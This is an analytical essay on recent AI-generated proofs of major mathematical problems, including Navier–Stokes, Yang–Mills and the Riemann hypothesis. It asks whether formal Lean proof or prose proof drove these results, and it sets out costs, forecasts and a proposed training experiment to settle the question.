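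OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September shows how separate finding a proof and formalizing it can be. *Matemaatikuid tabanud vapustused sarnanevad ärkava Vesuuviga*, Port's commentary for Estonian radio, gives the company's figures. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a proof of about 100 pages. If every agent ran the whole time, the search took about a century of agent time. Translating the proof into Lean took 17 hours, about a fifth as long as the search.

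These figures suggest that the agents turned to Lean after they had a proof. They may also have used it for smaller checks along the way, but the figures don't show whether they did. Hansen's team found that the translation into Lean changed the argument in places.

Human mathematicians contributed mainly through their earlier work. Before OpenAI settled the forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which an outside force pushes the fluid, mathematicians such as Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing similar breakdowns in related equations. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results on the day of OpenAI's announcement. On November 20 they claimed a stronger result, without the outside force. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Terence Tao called that proof readable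 but incomplete.

### The October release and Yang–Mills

OpenAI's October release is the best evidence of how much research mathematics a model can produce in prose with little help. Torres reports a comparison by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who found that most of the results came from a single prompt. That left little room to steer the model the way Alpöge later steered Claude.

Sources count the results in the 722 manuscripts differently. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and Kakaes counts 377. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, reports over 350 findings. The lower figures probably come from grouping related manuscripts.

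In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs, which cover about 42% of the main results, and confirming that they were internally consistent, though he says he understood none of them. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean proofs, but this is weak evidence for Lean because, if errors were equally common with and without Lean proofs, all three would still fall in the larger, unformalized group about one time in five. The formalized results may also have been easier.

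On October 26, OpenAI announced three more results. According to Hindustan Times, it released the model's output for two: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating needles and a disproof of a conjecture about how fast algorithms can run. It withheld the proof of the third, which concerned Yang–Mills theory.

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and that it has a mass gap, which means roughly that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part. Peter Woit of Columbia University, a critic of the announcement, quotes OpenAI's dates for the proof in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The models had a natural-language proof on September 9, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on October 16.

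Translating the 1,147-page manuscript into Lean took 37 days, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. The manuscript is about 11 times as long as the Navier–Stokes one, and the translation took about 50 times as long, although the two projects may have had very different amounts of computing power. OpenAI said it delayed the release until the Lean version was ready because the work was so long and complex.

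A committee of five physicists, led by David Gross, examined the proof and said on November 10 that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the prose. They published the code first and withheld the manuscript, an approach that a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI had already objected to. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that they have since released the manuscript. The manuscript also covers two further theories, including the theory of quarks, and the committee is far from finished assessing them.

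Woit's main objection, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, is that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. He points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes such a proof unless it comes with additional properties of the theory. If he is right, the Lean proof can be valid and still leave half of the prize problem unsettled, so the kernel can't resolve the dispute.

The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, which fits the data-abundance explanation quite well. Edward Witten, who helped write the problem's official statement, told the Economist that ten Balabans could have finished the job by the 1990s. He sees no comparable earlier work on the mass gap and guesses that a solution is far off. Lean would check a mass-gap proof just as reliably, so if AI solves the mass gap soon, the lack of earlier work will look like a much weaker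 reason to expect a long wait.

### Six weeks with Claude

The zeros of the zeta function determine the error in a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number. Up to a trillion, the estimate gives about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis would guarantee that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million.

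Few people expected a proof in 2026. A month earlier, Tao had suggested that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven prize problems by the end of the year.

Anthropic had already reported in August that a version of Claude, after failing to prove the hypothesis, had proved that a larger share of the zeros obey it than mathematicians had known. Claude first wrote up the result as a prose paper. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, then checked the paper while Claude and a third colleague produced a Lean version.

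The full proof took about six weeks, according to a BBC report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The timeline in Alpöge's four-page note runs from October 6 to November 16, when the only entry is "GRH", for the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The timeline's first entry is the "Stepanov determinant". thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* identifies this as an announcement by OpenAI. If that is right, the work began with an idea from a rival company's model.

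The name comes from Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. To limit how many points of a certain kind there can be, he built a polynomial that vanishes at every one of them, and vanishes m times over. This means roughly that its first m − 1 derivatives vanish there too. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even when each zero counts m times, so

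```
(number of points) × m  ≤  degree
```

A large m with a modest degree gives a tight limit on the number of points.

Whole numbers have no derivatives, which makes it hard to find anything that can play the part of m. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that one of the proof's central ideas is to build objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. A much simpler example shows how the two properties can limit the primes. Suppose a positive whole number D is divisible by the m-th power of every prime up to X. Then D is at least as large as the product of those powers, and taking logarithms gives

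```
m × (sum of log p over all primes p ≤ X)  ≤  log D
```

If another argument shows that D is fairly small, there can't be too many primes below X.

The actual proof gets its version of m from theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another. Alpöge writes that he and Claude considered applying many lifts in a chain, each imitating one unit of multiplicity, and that Claude suggested making the chain about √X long, which is about a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion.

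According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the argument, these chains lead to a one-sided bound. For any small ε, certain weighted counts of the primes up to x exceed their expected value by at most x^(1/2 + 9ε). The bound holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. A zero with real part greater than ½ would contradict it. The relevant zeros come in mirror-image pairs around ½, so ruling out zeros to the right also rules out zeros to the left. Lean has also checked these last steps separately, with the bound as an assumption, so nearly all the difficulty is in proving the bound.

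### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge says he saw how two different ideas worked together in a toy problem and guided Claude to a similar setting for the primes. He credits Claude with the length of the chain and with tens of other steps that surprised him. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to a very skilled jockey and Claude to a very fast horse.

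Nobody outside Anthropic can check this division of credit, because Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or his computing budget, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes. He is also an interested party, since he works for Anthropic and released the proof the day after the company's first day of trading. He acknowledges that the timing looks bad but says the cynical explanation is false. The proof is valid either way, but his account is most of the evidence for what Claude did.

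Claude, though, worked in areas Alpöge had not mastered. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He warns that his summary of them, based on a machine-written one, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the gaps in his knowledge include higher-rank automorphic forms. He therefore couldn't have refereed a prose version of the whole proof, even though he had helped to find it.

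### The missing prose proof

Alpöge wrote that he had tried to generate a prose version and reached more than 250,000 pages. Many newspapers reported this as the length of the proof. He later said the number was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He had not wanted to attach an unreadable paper to such a famous problem, so he had gone "off the Lean to lengthmaxx", meaning he tried to make the text as long as possible. The page count is therefore weak evidence of how long a serious explanation has to be.

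The Lean code was padded too, though less deliberately. Alpöge admitted that it was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles" and expected others to simplify it. On November 25, Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also released a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter edition passed all of his team's checks. The theorem statements are identical to the originals, and six kernels accepted the proof after a five-hour run. Andrew Sutherland got the same result in his own tests.

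A reliable checker made this possible. When an AI model shortens a prose proof, it may remove a step the argument needs, and a reader has to catch the mistake. In Lean, Claude could delete or rewrite whole sections that no person had understood, because the kernel would reject any version that no longer proved the theorem.

Progress on a prose version has been slower. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen claims in classical language but proves none of them outright. Root.cz describes two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which also relied heavily on AI and which no one had independently reviewed in full by the end of November. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a complete human-readable account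 by December.

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. AI graders can evidently find possible faults in a long research proof very quickly. But even if they had found none, mathematicians would still have had to read the 940 pages, whereas the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in Alpöge's proof within a day.

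### Objections and the Clay prize

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that several mathematicians criticized the release. Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible explanation first. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the proof does nothing to answer "why?", which he considers the purpose of mathematics.

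These are fair complaints about how to do mathematics, but they are not reasons to doubt the theorem. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who called the AI origin of the proof "slightly unsatisfying", told The New York Times he was 98 or 99 percent certain that it was right. The criticism does affect how much we can learn from the proof about AI's mathematical ability. Claude would deserve more credit for insight if the code contains a short and illuminating argument than if it is a vast amount of routine work, and nobody can tell yet which it is.

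The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". According to Business Standard, they require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Since nobody had published a complete account by December 2026, the prize could not be awarded under the present rules before December 2028, even for a proof with a Lean certificate.

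Other AI systems are already building on the proof. On November 29, Axiom Math announced an extension of it to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. The Lean code for the extension takes three results from the literature as axioms. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiled and used only those three extra axioms, but people still had to compare the axioms with the published theorems they are meant to represent.

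### Did Lean guide the search?

Lean can help find a proof as well as check it. If Claude tried a lemma, got an error from Lean and changed its plan, Lean contributed to the discovery. It is unclear from the published accounts of the Riemann work whether this happened.

Alpöge writes that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the arguments came first. The timeline entries that newspapers describe are mathematical steps, such as determinants and theta lifts, with no mention of Lean. His account of the √X idea also reads like a conversation between mathematicians. Lean couldn't have proposed a chain of that length, though it could have rejected a faulty proof that used one.

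The schedule suggests that Lean was involved earlier. Alpöge says that everything came together late on a Sunday night, and he released the code that Friday. If Claude wrote all 17 million lines in between, it averaged more than 40 lines a second around the clock. Thousands of agents might manage that, but it seems more likely that Claude was formalizing parts of the argument while still working out others. In that case, Claude would have seen the errors Lean reported during the search, and at least one of them would probably have changed the proof.

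The Lean kernel may also have helped earlier, during training. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained the internal version of Claude that Alpöge used, and OpenAI has not explained how it trained the models behind its results. Any of these models could have had a great deal of RL in Lean. That training might also make a model reason more carefully in prose, although nobody has shown that the skill carries over.

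### Two readings of the same results

On the data-abundance reading, the models succeeded because they had learned so much mathematics from prose. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands program, a network of results and conjectures linking number theory to automorphic forms. Nearly all of that work was written in ordinary mathematical language. The Yang–Mills proof completed a program that existed in Balaban's papers. Most of the October results came from a single prompt and still have no Lean proof. If models had needed Lean to find new theorems, we would expect far fewer results.

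The strongest evidence for the verifiability reading is the length of the Riemann proof. If each of the 76,000 lines in the short version is one step, and a model gets 99.99% of its steps right, it would write an error-free proof about once in 2,000 attempts. At 17 million lines, it would essentially never succeed. Some errors would be harmless or easy to repair, but someone would have to find them first. With Lean, the model can find and fix each error as it goes, and mathematicians can build on steps they don't understand.

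The proof also weakens the idea that a shortage of Lean text holds formal proof back. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) states that the code depends directly only on Mathlib. Mathlib contains only part of the mathematics involved, so Claude had to write the rest. Understanding AI estimates that the resulting code is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

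Missing definitions remained a serious obstacle for provers on the hardest algebra problems, but they mattered less here because the theorem itself uses definitions that people had already vetted. A definition that appears only inside the proof doesn't have to match the standard one, because the kernel will still reject the proof if the final theorem doesn't follow. So an AI model can write its own definitions for most of a long proof without anyone checking what they mean. The Yang–Mills theorem did not have this advantage, so the physicists had to compare the code with the problem.

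But the verifiability explanation is about what AI learns to do, and much of Lean's value in these cases was in showing people which results to believe. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents apparently had their proof before the formal version existed, so Lean made the result more credible but didn't help the agents find it. Support for the explanation would have to come from evidence that checking improved the models in training or redirected their searches. AlphaProof Nexus provides some, and the Riemann proof might if Anthropic released its records.

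So far, prose seems to have led in finding ideas, and Lean in turning the longest argument into a complete proof. By early December 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had a formal proof that several independent checkers had accepted, but no refereed, complete proof in prose. This is the opposite of what the simplest data-abundance explanation predicts, even if Claude learned most of the necessary mathematics by reading.

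| Result | Language of the idea | Lean proof | What people contributed | Who or what has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance counterexample, May | Prose | About a week later, by another AI system | Erdős posed the problem | Lean |
| AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős and OEIS problems | Lean | Part of the search | Mathematicians posed the problems | Lean |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes, September | Prose | 17 hours of translation after an 88-hour search | Earlier work on related equations; training undisclosed | Lean, but its proof differs from the paper's |
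| OpenAI's October release | Prose | About 42% of main results | Usually a single prompt; training undisclosed | Lean for the formalized results; about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release |
| OpenAI, Yang–Mills existence, October | Prose, by September 9 | Finished October 16 | Balaban's techniques; training undisclosed | Lean; five physicists compared the code with the problem, and Woit disputes that it meets the prize's terms |
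| Riemann hypothesis, November | Undisclosed, but probably prose | 17 million lines on November 20; about 76,000 on November 25 | Alpöge's steering; prompts, computing and training undisclosed | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers; no complete refereed prose proof |

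## What each explanation expects by 2028

By the end of 2028, either formal or natural-language proof could lead the other in four ways. AI systems could use it to find new results first, it could cost less per correct proof, it could supply most of the signal for training models, or it could be the kind that mathematicians accept.

A single result can favor natural-language proof on one of these counts and formal proof on another. OpenAI's agents apparently found their Navier–Stokes proof in prose, but according to Hindustan Times, mathematicians know the paper is worth understanding because it came with Lean code. OpenAI has not disclosed which kind of proof did more to train the agents.

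In the table below, "stated" means a supporter of the explanation has published the expectation, and "inferred" means it only follows from the explanation's reasoning. The last column is for the view that data and checking multiply each other's effects.

| Meaning of "lead" | Verifiability | Data abundance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new proofs first | Lean (inferred) | Prose (inferred) | Prose for ideas, with Lean correcting the search (inferred) |
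| Lowest cost per correct proof | Lean (inferred) | Prose (inferred) | Prose where models often succeed, Lean where they rarely do (inferred) |
| Most of the training reward | Lean (stated for superhuman AI, inferred for 2028) | Graded prose (inferred) | Graded prose on easier problems, Lean on harder ones (inferred) |
| What mathematicians accept as true | Lean (inferred) | Lean (stated by Kontorovich) | Lean (inferred) |

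### Finding new proofs first

Wei, writing about problems like the hexagon puzzle, predicted that any solvable problem that meets all five of his conditions will be solved "in the next few years". A Lean proof doesn't meet the last condition, because the kernel doesn't score partial progress, so his forecast doesn't strictly cover theorem proving. The expectation that Lean will lead is an inference. A system that searches in Lean can discard its own bad attempts without human help, so it should find more new theorems for the same amount of computing.

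A result from July 2026 fits Wei's forecast better than most theorems do. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's top model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about maps defined by polynomials. According to Fortune (2026), the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so under the conjecture no two points should map to the same place, but three do. Anyone can check this without Lean by calculating the determinant and substituting the three points, so the verifiability explanation can cover some discoveries that never involved formal proof.

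If the data-abundance explanation is right, prose should lead, because research ideas are mostly in papers and a model that learned from papers will probably work out its own ideas in the same language. The most specific forecast for prose is in An's *Forward looking*, which predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would write and check research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician. The forecast explicitly excluded formal proof in systems like Lean. The prediction about writing looks reasonable given the nine correct proofs out of ten in First Proof's third batch. The prediction about checking is more doubtful, because so much of the evidence for AI graders comes from contests. The forecast supports the expectation that prose will lead, but it is based on how quickly models improved in 2025, not on the supply of text.

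On the combined view, a model would come up with the idea in prose and test parts of it in Lean before finishing the whole argument. This will be hard to observe as translation into Lean gets faster. If translation takes minutes, the prose and Lean proofs will appear together, and their order will mean little. A developer could test the view better by turning Lean off during the search and counting how many results the system still finds.

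### The cost of a correct proof

Let a be the cost of writing one attempt and p the share of attempts that are correct. In prose, someone has to grade every attempt, at a cost of g each. In Lean, the kernel rejects bad attempts for almost nothing, but someone has to check once, at a cost of s, that the statement says what it should. The average cost of a correct proof is then

```
Prose:   (a + g) / p
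Lean:    a / p  +  s
```

In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote each proof for about $12, and half of its proofs passed. Grading took about a day and a half of expert time per proof. If an expert costs $500 a day, each correct proof cost about $1,500, nearly all of it for grading.

Suppose that Lean attempts also cost $12 but succeed only a tenth as often, because models were trained on less Lean. A correct Lean proof then costs $240 plus the cost of checking the statement. Lean is cheaper unless that check takes more than about two and a half days. The check took very little extra work for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement was already in Mathlib, but it might take far longer than two and a half days for the classification of finite simple groups.

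With an AI grader that costs $1 per attempt, a prose proof costs about $26 and becomes cheaper than a Lean proof. But if only one prose attempt in 100 is correct, most of the proofs that a fallible grader accepts are wrong, and someone would still have to find the correct ones.

The verifiability explanation predicts that Lean proofs will be cheaper than prose proofs, because grading makes up most of the cost and Lean nearly eliminates it. The data-abundance explanation predicts that prose proofs will be cheaper, because models succeed more often in prose and should also learn to grade it. The combined explanation predicts that the answer will depend on p and on whether the buyer will accept an AI model's approval of a proof. Developers training a model often accept it, but mathematicians who want to build on the theorem usually don't.

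### Most of the training signal

Human text will almost certainly supply most of the information that models gain from training in 2028, whichever explanation is right. By the estimate quoted earlier, a model gains about three bits from each token of pretraining text and at most one bit from a pass-or-fail attempt. A model that reads 100 billion tokens of mathematics would need at least 300 billion attempts to gain as much from RL. AlphaProof's RL produced about 100 million proofs, though these may have been only proof steps.

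A more useful question is whether developers doing RL on proofs get most of their rewards from Lean or from graders of prose. On the verifiability side, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, a 2025 essay, argues that a model can't become superhuman by learning from a fixed set of human solutions, because someone must verify solutions that people couldn't have produced. According to the essay, verification will probably require translating problems and solutions into formal language "to some degree", since a purely informal grader would be too easy to fool.

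The essay describes vastly superhuman mathematical AI as a serious possibility within four to eight years, or between 2029 and 2033. Such a system would take a couple of hours to formally prove or disprove anything a human mathematician could have settled informally in about ten years. Although this range starts after 2028, we can infer that a developer on course for 2029 would already be getting much of its reward from Lean by the end of 2028.

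One reply to the essay argues that AI models could instead become very reliable at checking informal proofs, since this is mostly how human mathematicians got better at proving things. The essay's author concedes that this is possible in principle and that formalization probably didn't drive the 2025 olympiad golds, but points out that AI models are less robust than people by default and already more skilled at formal proof than most mathematicians.

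This is the clearest disagreement between informed people about which kind of proof will matter for training. The evidence since then partly supports each side. DeepSeek and NVIDIA trained strong contest models on graded prose proofs, which is consistent with the reply, but they used problems that people had already solved or that the models often solved. The essay's argument is about problems that people haven't solved and models rarely solve, and it remains mostly untested on those.

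### What mathematicians accept

The three columns match on acceptance because acceptance depends on what mathematicians want from a proof, not on how AI learns. Even if prose is far better for finding theorems, people will still want a reliable way to sort through more results than they can referee. The last row of the table therefore can't help us choose between the explanations.

Mathematicians also accept proofs for different reasons. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that his concern is the consistency and reliability of mathematics. By that standard, a Lean proof with a well-vetted statement is about as good as a proof can be. Many others also want a proof to explain something. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao's reaction to the Riemann proof: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically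 from what they did."

Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Fields medalist Peter Scholze. He compared a record-setting elliptic curve of rank 29, which came with a geometric explanation, with newer curves of rank 30 and 31 that came only as equations. (The rank measures how many independent families of rational solutions an equation has.) Anyone who wants explanations will still ask for prose in 2028, even for theorems that Lean has checked.

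Some mathematicians may reject both. Scholze says he will not use AI, and the Association for Human Mathematics asks its members not to publish AI-generated work. A separate advisory group of senior mathematicians has asked AI companies to help fund human efforts to understand the results they release. If the companies agree, good prose explanations could appear sooner, but that would reflect money and human effort more than progress in AI.

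### Measures to follow

| Measure | Latest values |
|---|---|
| Delay between a complete prose proof and its Lean version | 17 hours for Navier–Stokes, 37 days for Yang–Mills |
| Time to formalize one page of the original | About 10 minutes for Navier–Stokes, 47 minutes for Yang–Mills, two hours for Fermat's Last Theorem |
| Share of AI-found results with Lean code that states the main theorem | About 35% of OpenAI's October release |
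| Success of one model on the same theorems in prose and in Lean | 90% and 0.44% for GLM-5.1 on undergraduate analysis |

The delay between a proof and its Lean version has been short since at least May, when the unit distance counterexample had a Lean version within about a week. But companies decide when to announce, which can hide the delay. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and its rival Tristan Buckmaster reported Lean proofs when they announced their results in September, so outsiders saw no delay. The useful dates are internal ones, such as those OpenAI gave for Yang–Mills.

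The time spent per page is a rough substitute for the cost of formalizing it. The figure for Fermat's Last Theorem is based on Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof, which Anthropic says Claude formalized in 11 days, working largely on its own. This probably overstates the cost per page, because Wiles relied on other people's theorems, which also had to be in Lean. Anthropic says the finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 10.5 million lines of code, excluding the automatically generated parts. That is about 81,000 lines per page of Wiles's proof. The three projects also used different numbers of agents, so a page that took less time did not necessarily cost less.

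Further falls in the delay or the cost would not favour either explanation much. Translation starts from prose written by humans or AI and relies on Lean to reject mistakes, so both explanations can account for it. We can use these two measures to estimate how long a shortage of Lean text will last.

The share of results with Lean code is more informative, but it depends on what people count. Xena's figure of around 45% for the October papers includes any Lean code, while the 35% in the table includes only code that states the main theorem. If models keep finding results in prose faster than anyone formalizes them, this share should fall. If systems increasingly search in Lean, it should rise towards 100%, since a theorem found that way has a Lean proof from the start.

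The gap on identical problems is the best of the four measures for comparing the explanations, provided the model has had serious training in both languages. GLM-5.1 may not have had much training in Lean. On PutnamBench, the gap between the best systems has almost disappeared. The test for 2028 is whether the same happens on research problems, which First Proof could measure by having its systems answer each problem in both forms.

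### How earlier forecasts did

In October 2025, Buzzard preferred combining language models with Lean to relying on prose alone. Events have mostly supported him, though developers usually added Lean after the discovery. One of the clearest successes was in his own project. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and that dozens of Claude agents formalized it in 11 days. He says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. For the two explanations, it is evidence that a shortage of Lean text need not stop AI from formalizing a very long argument when a prose proof exists. It doesn't show which kind of proof is better for finding new arguments.

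Christian Szegedy, a Google researcher who promoted autoformalization years before it worked well, warned of an AI "supermathematician" about five years ago. Buzzard told Fortune that the Jacobian counterexample shows language models could eventually become one. Autoformalization bears on both explanations because it translates plentiful prose into problems that Lean can check. The supermathematician forecast is about speed, since such a system could work in either formal or natural language.

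A scenario published in February 2025 by the writer L Rudolf L tests the verifiability explanation more directly. In the scenario, as quoted in a reply to *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize problem by using a huge amount of computing to search through proof trees. L Rudolf L also expected no shortage of good data in mathematics because "you can just check the proof". The scenario was right that AI would soon solve such a problem, but OpenAI did so first, apparently with a proof in prose, so the forecast was more accurate about speed than about method.

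Tao's forecasts are mostly about speed. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he predicted in late 2025 that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve a few high-profile ones. OpenAI's hundreds of October results suggest that he was roughly right, and perhaps too cautious about the timing. His guess for the Riemann hypothesis was at least a couple of decades too late by either published account. Hindustan Times reported him as saying that people and AI might prove it by 2050, and The New Indian Express as saying that it would not be proved before 2050.

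His reason is more relevant to the explanations than his date. In March, according to Understanding AI, he said the proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas nobody had linked. The data-abundance explanation will look stronger if mathematicians find that the proof combined existing theories in a new way. It will look weaker if they find that the proof created a new type of mathematics, because it will then be harder to argue that the model mainly drew on its training data.

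The superforecasters' 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved in 2026 is also only about speed, because a solution in either formal or natural language would have counted. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the institute's panel, whose 60 superforecasters earned that title in geopolitical tournaments. A single miss at 10% is weak evidence that they forecast badly, but the other forecasts were wrong in the same direction. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, forecasters still expected it to last until 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, as quoted by thezvi. Progress by 2028 may therefore be faster than today's forecasts imply.

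Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, drew a verifiability forecast from the proof. He expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which includes much more than mathematics. Anthropic hasn't published those methods, so nobody outside the company can yet say how much they relied on testing.

### The experiment that would decide most

The most informative experiment would be a version of the clean test described at the start. Two copies of one base model would be trained with RL on the same proof problems, one writing proofs in Lean, with Lean supplying the reward, and the other writing in prose, with an AI grader supplying it. Both would get the same total compute, including what the grader uses, and then take the same new test in Lean and in prose.

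| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Verifiability | Lean training improves Lean proofs more than prose training improves prose proofs |
| Data abundance | Prose training brings the larger improvement |
| Combined | Prose training brings more on problems the model often solves, Lean training on those it rarely solves |
| Skill carries over | Either kind of training improves both kinds of proof by similar amounts |

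Giving both copies the same amount of computing also removes most of the effect of investment. If the Lean copy then improved as much as the prose copy, prose's lead at the large companies might only reflect where they spent their money.

The researchers would have to decide beforehand how to measure improvement. Suppose the success rate rises from 50% to 75% in prose and from 1% to 5% in Lean. Prose improves more in percentage points (25 versus 4), but Lean improves more in the odds of success, which rise about fivefold in Lean and threefold in prose. A fairer comparison would use problems on which the model starts with the same success rate in both languages.

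Both copies start from the same base model, so this design tests the reward much better than the supply of text. A supporter of the data-abundance explanation could say that the base model was trained on too little Lean. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with a base model trained on, say, ten times as much Lean. If the extra text helped more than replacing the AI grader with a perfect checker did, that would be good evidence for data abundance. Running all this at several model sizes would be expensive, but a small model would be enough for a first attempt if the problems were easy enough.

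Experiments already described cover parts of this. Plesner and colleagues varied the reward for one model, but on Python programs rather than proofs. DeepSeek compared a prover with a related general-purpose model, but on only 15 problems and without giving both equal computing power. The experiment using RL on counterexamples tested whether skill carries over, but only to final answers.

In February 2026, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. The AI had no special training in theorem proving, according to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the language's chief architect, who adds that people had not expected such a proof to be possible yet. This is informal evidence that skill at programming may carry over to formal proof, but the model could also have been trained on a good deal of Lean, and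 there was no differently trained copy to compare it with.
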